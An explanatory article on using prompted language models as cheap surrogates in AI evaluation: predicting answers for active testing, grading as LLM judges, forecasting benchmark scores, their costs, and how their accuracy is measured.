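# Using language models as cheap surrogate predictors for AI evaluation tasks

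## What a surrogate predictor replaces in an evaluation

In AI evaluation, a surrogate predictor is a cheap model that replaces a more expensive part of the test. The easiest surrogate to set up is a language model given an instruction and a few solved examples. It predicts something the evaluator would otherwise have to pay for, such as the right answer to a question, an expert's verdict on a piece of work, or the score a system will get on a whole test. How much the prediction is worth depends on which of these it replaces and which parts of that test cost the most.

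### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation begins with a pool of items, such as multiple-choice questions, sentences to classify, software faults to repair or requests for legal memos. The system under test, called the target system, produces an output for each item. It includes the language model, the model's settings, and the software and tools around it. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a comparison of agent set-ups in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold, and the surrounding software was a main cause.

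An evaluator needs labels, the trusted information used to decide whether an output is good. A label can be a reference answer or an expert's grade. A reference answer belongs to the test item, so the evaluator can obtain it once and reuse it for every later system. An expert's grade applies only to one output of one system, so the next system's output needs a new grade.

Comparing output with label gives a loss, in the simplest case 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The average loss over the pool is the risk:

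R = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here N is the number of items, xᵢ is the i-th item, f(xᵢ) is the target system's output on it, yᵢ is its label and ℓ is the loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, the risk is the share of wrong answers, so an accuracy of 80% means a risk of 0.20.

An evaluator usually cannot get labels for all N items. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) considers the case where items are plentiful but the label budget covers only M of them. The usual remedy is uniform sampling, which means labelling M items picked at random with equal chances and averaging their losses. This estimate is right on average over many draws, but an evaluator makes only one draw, and with few labels the estimate can be far from the true value.

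### Where the cost arises

Running the system costs most when the items are long tasks. An agent (a language model that works in steps with tools such as a command line) may make dozens of model calls on one item. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites prices taken from a public leaderboard in June 2026. One pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues to fix, cost between $715 and $935 for each of three frontier models, and a pass over SWE-bench Multimodal cost up to $2,270. Prices differ widely even between systems with the same score. In September 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 the same score on its general index, but Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable cost $7.63.

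Developers seldom run an evaluation only once. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) points out that a recent model release reports 40 or more benchmarks, and the developer has already run many of them repeatedly to compare versions. Agents also behave differently from run to run. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks once each. Hugging Face estimates that eight repeats would cost roughly $320,000.

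Labels are the main expense where only experts can supply them. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) notes that a single label in scientific work can take weeks in the laboratory. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of realistic work tasks from 44 occupations, in which graders compare a system's work with a human professional's. It reports that an expert needed 109 minutes on average to assess a piece of work, or about $86 at median wages, which is probably an underestimate because the graders were senior people. Each system faced nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks. At $86 each, those 1,980 comparisons would cost about $170,000 per system. The actual cost may have been lower, because the 109 minutes describe a grader's first encounter with a task.

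Building the test is the least visible cost. *GDPval* gives no total, but *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates it at $566,296, based on 30 tasks in each of 44 occupations, five expert reviews per task, and 109 minutes per review at each occupation's average wage. The figure is rough because it uses the time for grading an output in place of the time for reviewing a task. It also leaves out the cost of writing the tasks, so the true cost was probably higher. The same paper puts the cost of a comparable set written by language models at under $1,000, but writing test items is a different task from predicting results on them.

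The cost of running a model and the cost of grading its work need not rise together. SWE-bench Verified checks each fix with automatic software tests, so nearly all the money goes on running the agent. On GDPval, nearly all of it goes on grading. GPT-5 produced its work for less than a dollar, about 1/474 of the cost of the human professional's time, and having an expert judge that work cost $86. A surrogate that predicts grades would therefore save a lot of money on GDPval but almost none on SWE-bench Verified.

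### Three things a surrogate can predict

A surrogate can replace the right answer to an item with a prediction. It reads the item and gives a probability for each possible answer, without regard to what the target system said. Using these predictions as an answer key is risky because the key would mark the target system wrong wherever the target is right and the surrogate is not. It is safer to use the surrogate to find items where the target system is likely to fail and collect most of the real labels for those items, a method known as active testing. The final score then still depends on real labels, and the surrogate only reduces how many the evaluator needs.

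An answer-predicting surrogate can also reduce how often the target system has to run. In the standard form of the method, the target system must answer every item in the pool before the evaluator can choose among them. Berrada and colleagues found that choosing items by the surrogate's own uncertainty still worked well, and this let them run the target system only on the chosen items. They also tested the reverse problem, where all the labels already exist and the aim is to run the target on fewer items. Subsets picked by the surrogate did better than random subsets on three of four datasets and about as well on the fourth.

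A language model used as a judge replaces the grade an expert would give an output. It reads the item and the target system's output and returns a proxy score. This saves expert time and works for essays, reports and code, where no single reference answer exists. The evaluator must still run the target system, because the judge needs an output to read.

The judge can also be expensive. PaperBench asks an agent to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. According to Hugging Face's figures, running the agent with OpenAI's older model o1 cost about $8,000, and grading the results with the small model o3-mini cost $1,320. Grading with o1 would have cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 in all, which is about twice the cost of the run.

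The evaluator also needs some real grades to learn how far to trust the judge. GDPval's automated grader, which was trained rather than just prompted, agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Despite this small gap, Patwardhan and colleagues do not treat the grader as a full substitute for experts. An agreement rate doesn't show the direction of the errors. If a judge scores one system too generously, that system's overall score will be too high, and having the judge read more outputs won't fix this. The size of this shift is called the judge bias.

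A surrogate can also forecast a system's score on a whole test without predicting its results on individual items. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) gave language models only a written description of a test and its set-up and asked them what score a given system had reached. Nobody has to run the system or grade its answers, and the test need not exist yet. This is therefore the only kind of surrogate that can spare a developer from building a test that would turn out too easy or too hard. Park and colleagues propose using these forecasts to decide which tests to build or run first, but say that the forecasts do not replace running the tests.

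Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a system's name, a few public facts about it and some sample questions, and asked it to estimate the system's accuracy. The estimate, made before the system had answered anything, was about as accurate as one based on grading four to eight of its answers. The method depends on the surrogate having learned something about the system in training, and it is less accurate for systems and tests that appeared after the surrogate's training data ends.

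Zeng and Papailiopoulos forecast scores without a language model, using purely statistical methods to fill the gaps in a table of published results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Five known scores were enough to recover a model's other scores with a median error of about four points. Unlike prompting a language model with a description, this method requires running those five tests and already having many other models' scores on the benchmarks being predicted.

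### Prompting instead of training

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer set during training. The usual way to turn a model into a specialised predictor is to train it further, measuring its errors on many solved examples and gradually adjusting the weights to reduce those errors. Few-shot prompting, also called in-context learning, does not change the weights. The evaluator writes a prompt containing an instruction, a few solved examples and the new item, and the model continues the pattern. For example, a prompt for predicting whether a film review is positive or negative might contain ten reviews with their correct labels, followed by an eleventh without one.

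In *EarlyEval*, Shi and colleagues trained small decision-tree models to predict whether an agent's run would succeed, so that they could stop the run as soon as its outcome became predictable. The training runs had known outcomes and came from a collection of more than 21,000 runs on three benchmarks. The trained predictor assesses an unfinished run in under a millisecond on one processor core, which is fast enough to use after every step. A prompted language model would need no past runs, but calling it at every step would cancel much of the saving from stopping early. Training therefore suits an established benchmark that has a large archive of results and needs constant predictions. For a new benchmark with no archive, prompting may be the only practical choice.

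The examples in the prompt also need labels, so putting ten of 100 labeled examples in the prompt leaves 90 for the evaluation itself. A handful of examples may not be enough, either. *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that the success of in-context learning varies widely from task to task. It trains a second model that uses the first model's confidence to estimate how accurate the first model will be on a new task.

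In their 2021 work on active testing, Kossen and colleagues trained a separate predictive model as the surrogate. They recommended retraining it after every new label, if computing power allowed, so that each choice of item used everything learned so far. A year later, in *Active Surrogate Estimators*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues computed the risk itself from the surrogate's predictions for the whole pool, again updating the surrogate during the test. Both methods assumed that labels were so expensive that the expense of computing hardly mattered. That was reasonable for the image classifiers of the time, but retraining a large language model a hundred times during one test takes too much computing to ignore. In 2025 Berrada and colleagues replaced the retraining with a fixed prompt built from a few randomly chosen labelled items. The surrogate could be much smaller than the system being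 tested. For example, a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion weights worked for evaluating the version with 70 billion. Across four text-classification datasets, the error of the estimated risk fell by a median of 32% compared with uniform sampling with the same number of labels. Classification has a short list of possible answers, however. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues found that a straightforward extension of the method to free-text answers did no better than random choice, and they had to redesign both how items are chosen and how the score is computed.

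### A worked case

Suppose an evaluator has a pool of 2,000 items and can afford to label 100. The target system is right on 80% of the pool (1,600 items), and the evaluator is trying to estimate this unknown figure. At GDPval's $86 per expert grade, 100 labels cost $8,600, and labelling the whole pool would cost $172,000. Running the system on all 2,000 items at $3.26 each would add $6,520.

Under uniform sampling, the typical error of the estimated accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or four percentage points. (Because the sample comes from a pool of only 2,000, the exact figure is 3.9.) About 95% of such samples will give an accuracy between 72% and 88%. That is enough to tell a good system from a poor one, but not to separate this system from one that is right on 77% of the items. Halving the error would take about 350 labels and cost about $30,000.

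Each kind of surrogate is used at a different stage in this case. One that predicts answers can go through all 2,000 items and suggest which 100 to label. This could improve on a random sample, which would contain only about 20 of the system's 400 mistakes. A judge can supply 2,000 proxy scores to use alongside the 100 expert grades, provided the system has answered every item. A forecast based on the system's name can be made before any of this, but if it is only as informative as four to eight graded answers, it will hardly change an estimate already based on 100.

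## How a prompt becomes a predictor

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, with higher scores for tokens that are more likely to come next. To use the model as a surrogate, the evaluator writes a prompt that ends where the missing information belongs. That information may be the right option, a free-text answer, a grade or a system's accuracy, and each requires a different way of getting a prediction from the model.

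### Fixed options

When an item has a short list of possible answers, the evaluator can read the prediction directly from the token scores. In the recipe of Berrada and colleagues, the prompt starts with an instruction, for example to classify a sentence as positive or negative. Fifty solved examples follow, each made up of a sentence, the word "Answer" and the correct label. The prompt ends with the new sentence and the word "Answer", so that a label should come next. The evaluator takes the scores of the label tokens, ignores all other tokens, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

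p(y) = exp(z_y) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Here z_y is the score of the token for label y, and the sum runs over all the labels. If "positive" has a score of 3 and "negative" a score of 1, the exponentials are about 20.1 and 2.7, which gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

Some labels take more than one token. Llama 2 has a single token for "objective" but splits "subjective" into "subject" and "ive", so Berrada and colleagues used the score of "subject", the core of the word. This works only if the labels' core tokens differ. Labels such as "very likely" and "very unlikely" start with the same token, so the evaluator would have to rename them, for instance to A and B.

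The rescaled probabilities always sum to one, even if the model gave most of its probability to words that are not labels. A badly worded prompt can therefore produce normal-looking numbers. The evaluator can catch this by adding up the probabilities of the label tokens before rescaling. A total near zero means the model was about to write something other than a label.

Berrada and colleagues picked the examples at random while keeping each class in the same proportion as in the whole dataset, and found that this improved accuracy. They shuffled the examples once and kept that order for every item. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, they used only five examples because of the limit on prompt length.

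A judge's verdict can come from token probabilities too. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes judges that choose between responses A and B with a single token, whose probability indicates the judge's confidence. If a provider does not reveal token probabilities, the evaluator can ask the same question many times and count how often each option comes up, but this takes many more calls.

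### Free text, grades and accuracy

A question such as "Why did the bridge collapse?" has no fixed list of labels, and the same answer can be worded in many ways. The evaluator therefore randomly samples several answers from the surrogate and groups those that mean the same thing. If seven of ten answers give metal fatigue as the cause, two give an overload and one gives the foundations, the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Semantic entropy, a measure of the surrogate's uncertainty, is calculated from such groups. The grouping usually requires another language model, whose mistakes affect the probabilities. If it wrongly merged fatigue with overload, the surrogate would appear to give one answer a probability of 0.9.

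Solved examples keep the answers short and similar in form, which makes them easier to group. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) put five solved examples in the prompt when they had nine language models answer trivia questions.

A judge's prompt contains a rubric (the grading rules), usually some graded examples, and the output to grade. The template in *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges* (2026) has separate slots for the task type, instructions, examples, input and scoring rules. The rubric can be short. Thakur and colleagues adapted the guidelines they had written for human graders and asked the judge for one word, "correct" or "incorrect".

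Adding one sentence to the rubric can make a judge more accurate. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had judges score four responses to the same query from 1 to 10, and counted a judge as right if the best response got the highest score. When they added a sentence on what matters for the type of query, such as valid reasoning in mathematics, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 74.7%. Most of the gain came from the mathematics and safety queries.

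The surrogate predicts a system's accuracy by writing a number. Shan and colleagues' prompt contains eight solved cases, each with some questions from a public benchmark, the name of a system and the accuracy it reached. The prompt then lists up to eight questions from the new benchmark and describes the system whose accuracy the surrogate must estimate, including its provider, its release date, the software around the model and the reasoning setting. Shan and colleagues moved each estimate a quarter of the way towards 50%, so that 90% became 80%. This limits the error when an extreme estimate is wrong.

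### What the examples contribute

Berrada and colleagues measured how often two versions of Llama 2 chose the right label, with and without solved examples in the prompt.

| Test | Always giving the commonest answer | 7B, no examples | 7B, with examples | 70B, no examples | 70B, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (positive or negative) | 56% | 64% | 92% | 77% | 94% |
| Subjective or objective | 51% | 49% | 90% | 55% | 96% |
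| Financial news (three classes) | 61% | 67% | 91% | 26% | 94% |
| Hate speech (yes or no) | 89% | 11% | 89% | 84% | 90% |
| MMLU (four options) | about 25% | 35% | 42% | 61% | 65% |

Subjective and objective sentences are about equally common in the test that asks the model to tell them apart, so the large gain cannot come from knowing their frequencies. The examples probably showed the model what the labels mean in this dataset, where the subjective sentences come from film reviews and the objective ones from plot summaries. The gain on MMLU was small. That test depends on knowledge of many subjects, which five examples cannot supply.

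The smaller model's score on hate speech rose from 11% to 89% with examples, but it may have learned little more from them than that "no" is the usual answer. Only 11% of the sentences contain hate speech, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 11%, and one that always answered "no" would score 89%. The model's loss suggests that it also learned something else. Berrada and colleagues used the logarithmic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Giving every sentence an 11% chance of being hate speech would produce a loss of about 0.35, while the model with examples reached 0.30.

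Examples can convey class frequencies only if there are enough of them. A random sample of 50 sentences from this dataset would usually include between two and ten that contain hate speech, but a random sample of five has a 56% chance of including none. An evaluator with a new, unlabelled pool often does not know the true proportions and has to rely on such a sample.

When a judge assigns grades, examples show it how to use the scale. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) describes using Llama models to grade short structured interviews. The models tended to score too generously. On one interview question, adding a low-scoring, a middling and a high-scoring example raised agreement with the human scores from 0.215 to a still low 0.363, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Examples from only one end of the scale worked less well. High-scoring ones made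 the judge even more generous, and low-scoring ones didn't show it what a top answer looks like.

Lail and Markham's results also suggest that examples mainly help the judge use the scale consistently. They gave the judge one scored response to a different query as a reference, and accuracy rose from 71.7% to 72.4% with a good response and to 73.8% with a poor one. A reference from a different type of query worked as well as one from the same type. The judge model itself produced the reference score, so the score could not have conveyed any human standard. The benefit disappeared when they averaged eight scores for each response, because averaging had already removed most of the random variation.

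### How choice, order and number change the predictions

Evaluators choose examples in different ways. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, chose sentences on which the human raters agreed and whose average score was close to a whole point on the scale. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a judge of short stories. Its developers grouped the stories by their human scores and took representative examples from the groups. Clear cases make good reference points, while a varied set also covers unusual combinations of scores. Neither paper compares the two approaches.

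The most helpful examples may also be the hardest to get. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites a comparison by McKechnie and colleagues of seven ways to choose examples for judging whether a document is relevant to a search query. Using many examples from the same query worked best, though they tested only one model, with 8 billion parameters. *LLMs as Assessors* notes that labelling examples for every query is impractical when there are many queries. Doing so would also require most of the labelling that the surrogate was meant to avoid.

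The order of the examples also affects the prediction. In the interview study, results got worse with four or five examples because the predicted score moved towards that of the last example in the prompt. Berrada and colleagues used a fixed order, which prevents this effect from varying between items, but any bias from the order still affects every item. An evaluator can check for this bias by reversing the examples on a few dozen items and comparing the predictions.

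Newer models often gain nothing from examples. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could replace one of three human annotators without lowering their agreement by more than a small margin. Across 201 combinations of 18 models and 20 datasets, the models passed in 37.3% without examples and 35.3% with them. With examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from passing on 13 of 20 datasets to 16, while GPT-5.6 Luna went from seven of 17 to five. Some of this difference may be chance, since each model was tested on so few datasets. In the same study, adding more examples sometimes helped, but the trend was mixed and depended on the dataset.

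Examples can also make a judge much less accurate. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) added two to four random examples to a prompt for choosing the better of two responses. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 64.9%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 64.4% to 70.7%. The only safe way to tell whether examples help a given judge is to test the prompt with and without them on labelled outputs.

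Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried much longer prompts in *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, giving GPT-4o up to 128 graded answers to school mathematics problems. With more examples, GPT-4o more often gave the same answer the same grade twice, provided that the examples included written reasons for their grades. This consistency is only weak evidence of accuracy, since a judge that gave every answer a 7 would be perfectly consistent. A language model also wrote the reasons, so the examples added no human judgement.

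Changing a judge's prompt can shift the score of the system under test even when the judge's accuracy barely changes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models check answers to very hard questions against the verified answers, and the models were right 96.5% of the time on average. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81% of their mistakes with a minimal prompt but 52% with a long one, so with the long prompt, wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers nearly cancelled out. At 96.5% accuracy, this would reduce the amount by which the judges inflate the score from about 2.2 percentage points to about 0.2. Besides examples, the long prompt contained detailed instructions and a reasoning procedure, so the examples may not have caused the change. For most items, the verdict counted as correct was the one that at least 90% of the judges agreed on, which probably makes the accuracy figure somewhat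 too high.

### What a prompted surrogate costs

With a fixed prompt, the surrogate processes each item only once. In the earlier case of 2,000 items and 100 labels, this takes 2,000 predictions. Retraining after every label would take nearly 200,000, because each new version has to repeat the predictions for the rest of the pool.

Lail and Markham give prices from early 2026, when GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 per million tokens read and $15 per million tokens written. Suppose that 50 short examples take up 2,000 tokens, and the instruction and the new item take up another 100. The 2,000 prompts then contain 4.2 million tokens, which would cost $10.50 to read with GPT-5.4 or $3.15 with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. Prompts for a judge are longer because they include the outputs to be graded. At 3,000 tokens each, 2,000 of them would still cost only $15 to read with GPT-5.4.

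The judge's output adds to the cost. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) asked its judge for the score before the explanation. This cut each judgement from about 150 tokens to 10, and the scores agreed better with those of human graders. At GPT-5.4's price, the change would save $4.20 on 2,000 judgements. Output length matters more in a study like that one, with hundreds of thousands of judgements, or with models that reason at length before they answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that lowering the reasoning effort from medium to low did not change accuracy when judges were given the verified answer. Grading without a reference answer may need more reasoning.

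Lail and Markham got a larger improvement by asking for eight scores per response and averaging them. This raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%, at five times the cost. With the same method, GPT-5.4 mini reached 79.2% for only 1.2 times the cost of asking GPT-5.4 for one score. Much of the gain may come from breaking ties, which counted as mistakes. Averaging reduced ties from 20.4% of GPT-5.4's cases to 4.5%.

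These sums are small compared with the cost of labelling the examples. At $86 per expert grade, 50 graded examples cost $4,300. If those 50 come out of a budget of 100 labels, only 50 remain for the evaluation, and the typical error under uniform sampling rises from 4 to 5.7 percentage points. The surrogate has to offset this increase before it saves anything. With five examples, the error rises only to 4.1 points.

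Berrada and colleagues seem to have counted the examples in this way. When the target system had no examples in its prompt, their results for a surrogate with 50 examples start at 100 labels, while those for uniform sampling start at 50. The story judge's developers similarly set aside a fifth of their 97 human-rated stories as possible examples and kept the rest to check the judge's scores. An evaluator who reuses the prompt for later systems can spread the work of labeling the examples over several evaluations.

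### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a model further on solved examples. It can use thousands of them, and the prompt no longer has to repeat them. A small model can then match a much larger one on the task it was trained for. Huang and colleagues tested four fine-tuned judges, each with 7 or 13 billion weights. On the test made for it, the judge Prometheus gave scores that correlated at 0.86 with the reference scores, compared with 0.74 for a prompted GPT-4. The reference scores also came from GPT-4, so the result is better evidence of how closely training can copy one grader's scoring than of how well the judge agrees with people.

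The advantage disappeared when the format changed. Prometheus was trained to score one response at a time. When Huang and colleagues had it choose the better of two responses, it agreed with human annotators only 29% of the time. Scoring the two responses separately and comparing the scores raised this to 45%, still far below GPT-4's 76%. They also trained DeBERTa, a much simpler text classifier, on the same data. It came close to or beat the fine-tuned judges on three of the four tests that resembled the judges' training data, which suggests that the judges had become classifiers for one particular task.

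Predictors trained on one dataset can also do badly on another. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared prompted judges with two widely used toxicity classifiers, Detoxify and Perspective API, on new sentences that people had rated from 1 to 7. The classifiers' average ratings were 1.03 and 0.82 points too low. Prompted judges were off by 0.21 points on average, even without examples. Part of the gap may come from converting the classifiers' probabilities to a seven-point scale.

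A fine-tuned judge can also become outdated as the systems it grades improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick the correct answer from a pair, using answers to mathematics problems from older, weaker models. The judges' accuracy was 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points lower on pairs from newer, stronger models. Outdated training data was at least partly responsible, because judges trained on the newer answers did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on the same pairs. Some of the drop may also have occurred because stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the judges also did worse on questions they had not seen in training, by up to 10.2 points.

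Singh and colleagues repaired much of the damage by training the old judges further on newer answers. For two of the three models they tried, this closed almost all of the gap with a judge trained on the newer answers from the start. The method still requires new labelled answers and another training run each time the systems change.

The examples in a judge's prompt can become outdated in the same way, because they also show the work of particular systems. Replacing them takes only a few new grades and an edit to the prompt.

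## How the accuracy of a surrogate is measured

A prompted surrogate returns a prediction for every item, even when it has no basis for one. The evaluator measures the accuracy of these predictions by comparing a set of them with known outcomes. The right measure depends on how the evaluator will use the predictions, because a surrogate can score well on one measure and badly on another.

### Answers and probabilities

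Accuracy is the share of items on which the surrogate's most likely answer is correct. It suits a surrogate that returns only a verdict. It does not account for confidence, so a correct answer given 51% probability counts as much as one given 99%. Always predicting the most common class can also produce high accuracy, as in the hate-speech test.

Two other measures use the probabilities themselves:

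Log loss = −(1/n) · Σ log pᵢ(yᵢ)

Brier score = (1/n) · Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

In the log loss, pᵢ(yᵢ) is the probability the surrogate gave to the right answer on item i. This form of the Brier score applies to yes-or-no outcomes, where pᵢ is the predicted probability of "yes" and yᵢ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Both measures have their lowest expected value when the predicted probability equals the true probability. For example, if an outcome occurs 80% of the time, predicting 0.8 gives an expected Brier score of 0.16, predicting 0.9 gives 0.17 and predicting 1 gives 0.20.

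The Brier score and log loss differ in how they treat confident mistakes. A surrogate that gives the right answer a probability of only 0.01 gets a Brier score of 0.98 on that item, close to the maximum of 1. Its log loss is 4.6, and log loss keeps growing as the probability approaches zero. A few such items can dominate the average log loss, including items with wrong labels. On the film-review test, Berrada and colleagues looked at the 45 sentences on which the larger Llama 2 had a loss above 5 and found that 75% of them had the wrong label. Log loss suits active testing, which has to find the target's confident mistakes. The Brier score is a safer average for comparing predictors across many tests.

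A Brier score of 0.25 is the usual reference point, since always predicting one half produces it. AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026* describes a Stanford laboratory's contest that extends the score to predictors that learn from graded answers. Each entry predicts whether an AI system will answer questions correctly, first without seeing any of the system's graded answers and then after seeing 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 of them. The final score is a weighted average of the six Brier scores, with weights of 0.1 for the first and last and 0.2 for the others. For example, Brier scores of 0.22, 0.18, 0.145, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.09 give a final score of 0.140. Half the weight falls on the stages with three answers or fewer, where a surrogate is most useful.

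Calibration error measures whether the probabilities match the observed frequencies. The evaluator sorts the predictions into bins, usually ten of equal width, and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of "yes" outcomes:

Calibration error = Σ_b (n_b/n) · |average prediction in b − observed share in b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. If 40 predictions average 0.85 and the system was right on 28 of those items, or 70%, the gap in that bin is 15 points. Calibration matters most when the evaluator plans to average the probabilities into an overall score, because consistent overconfidence would bias the score. Good calibration is not enough by itself. If a system is right on 80% of items, predicting 0.8 for every item gives a calibration error of zero but doesn't show which items the system gets wrong. The measure is also unreliable in small samples. With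 five items in a bin near 0.85, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 16 points. For this reason, AIMS reports calibration error only as a diagnostic.

### Agreement with a human grader

For a judge that accepts or rejects outputs, the simplest measure is the percentage of outputs on which it agrees with an expert. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and two common coefficients subtract it in the same way:

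coefficient = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of outputs on which the two graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance alone. To calculate p_e for Cohen's kappa, the evaluator multiplies the two graders' rates for each verdict and adds the products. For Scott's pi, the evaluator averages the two graders' rates for each verdict, then squares the averages and adds them.

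If an expert accepts 90 of 100 outputs and the judge accepts all 100, they agree on 90%. Cohen's chance agreement is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90, so kappa is 0. Scott's is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so pi is about −0.05. Pi is lower because it penalizes the judge for accepting more often than the expert, while kappa takes each grader's acceptance rate as given. Thakur and colleagues switched from kappa to pi for this reason. Pi is the better choice when the judge's average grade will replace the expert's, since the two then need to accept equally often.

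Another approach measures separately the share of good outputs that a judge accepts (sensitivity) and the share of bad outputs that it rejects (specificity). Youden's J is their sum minus one, so it is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing judges by J or by the average of sensitivity and specificity, which ranks judges identically. They point out that ordinary accuracy depends on the share of outputs that are good. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60 is 91.5% accurate when 90% of the outputs are good, but 77.5% accurate when half are. Its J is 0.55 in both cases.

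J also has a direct meaning when the evaluator compares two systems. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, starts from the share of outputs that a judge accepts:

p = θ · sensitivity + (1 − θ) · (1 − specificity)

Here θ is the system's true accuracy. The difference between two systems' values of this expression is J times the difference in their true accuracies. With a J of 0.55, a real gap of 10 points would therefore appear as 5.5 points. This holds only if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both systems. In one of Fiedler's tests, on biology questions, the same judge had a J of 0.09 for one system's answers and 0.38 for another's, so the evaluator should measure J separately for each system.

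### Finding the items a system gets wrong

In active testing the surrogate has to predict where the target system will do badly, which is not the same as answering correctly itself. The relevant quantity is the target's expected loss if the surrogate's probabilities were true. With log loss this is:

a(x) = −Σ_y π(y|x) · log f(y|x)

π(y|x) is the surrogate's probability for answer y to item x, and f(y|x) is the target's. Suppose the target gives "positive" a probability of 0.9. The expected loss is 0.22 if the surrogate gives it 0.95, but 1.64 if the surrogate gives it 0.3. The higher loss makes the item a much better candidate for labelling.

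Once the labels are known, the evaluator can compute the target's actual loss on each item and correlate it with the expected loss. A correlation near 1 means the surrogate identifies the right items, while one near 0 means its choices are close to random, as happened with one of Berrada and colleagues' pairings of surrogate and target. An accurate surrogate can still have a low correlation if it makes the same mistakes as the target, because the two models then agree on the items that most need a label.

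The correlation is a diagnostic, but the evaluator ultimately cares about the error in the estimated risk. Liu and colleagues measured this error by repeating the whole procedure 3,000 times on a fully labelled pool. They then divided the mean squared error by that of uniform sampling with the same number of labels. Because the squared error of uniform sampling is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, a ratio of 0.75 means that uniform sampling would need about a third more labels to do as well. Both the correlation and this ratio require labels for far more items than active testing would label, so researchers compute them on existing benchmarks, and an evaluator with a new pool has to assume that the results also hold there.

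### Whole scores

For a surrogate that forecasts a system's overall score, the mean absolute error is the average distance between forecast ŝ and true score s:

MAE = (1/n) · Σ |ŝᵢ − sᵢ|

Zeng and Papailiopoulos use the median distance instead of the mean, because a few very large misses would dominate the mean. The median better describes a typical forecast, but it does not show how bad the worst forecasts are.

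The Pearson correlation measures whether forecasts and true scores rise and fall together:

r = Σ (ŝᵢ − ŝ̄)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ (ŝᵢ − ŝ̄)² · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² )

A bar over a symbol denotes an average. The correlation r stays the same if we add the same number to every forecast or multiply them all by the same positive number. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs of systems that the forecasts put in the right order, and random guessing gives 50% on average.

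These measures can disagree completely, as an invented example with four systems shows.

| | True score | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 60 | 75 | 67 |
| System 2 | 64 | 79 | 66 |
| System 3 | 68 | 83 | 65 |
| System 4 | 72 | 87 | 68 |
| Mean absolute error | | 15 | 4 |
| Correlation | | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

Surrogate A overestimates every system's score by 15 points but ranks the four systems perfectly. A buyer could use it to pick the best system, but a regulator checking whether each system reaches 75% would wrongly pass all four. Surrogate B predicts the general level of the scores correctly, so a regulator using it would correctly fail all four, but it is no better than chance at identifying which of two systems is stronger.

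Thakur and colleagues found a real case like surrogate A. Besides language models, they tested a crude grader that accepted any answer that contained the reference answer word for word. Its scores for nine systems were 10 to 22 points below the human scores because it rejected correct answers that were worded differently. Yet its rank correlation with the human scores, which compares only the order of the systems, was 0.99.

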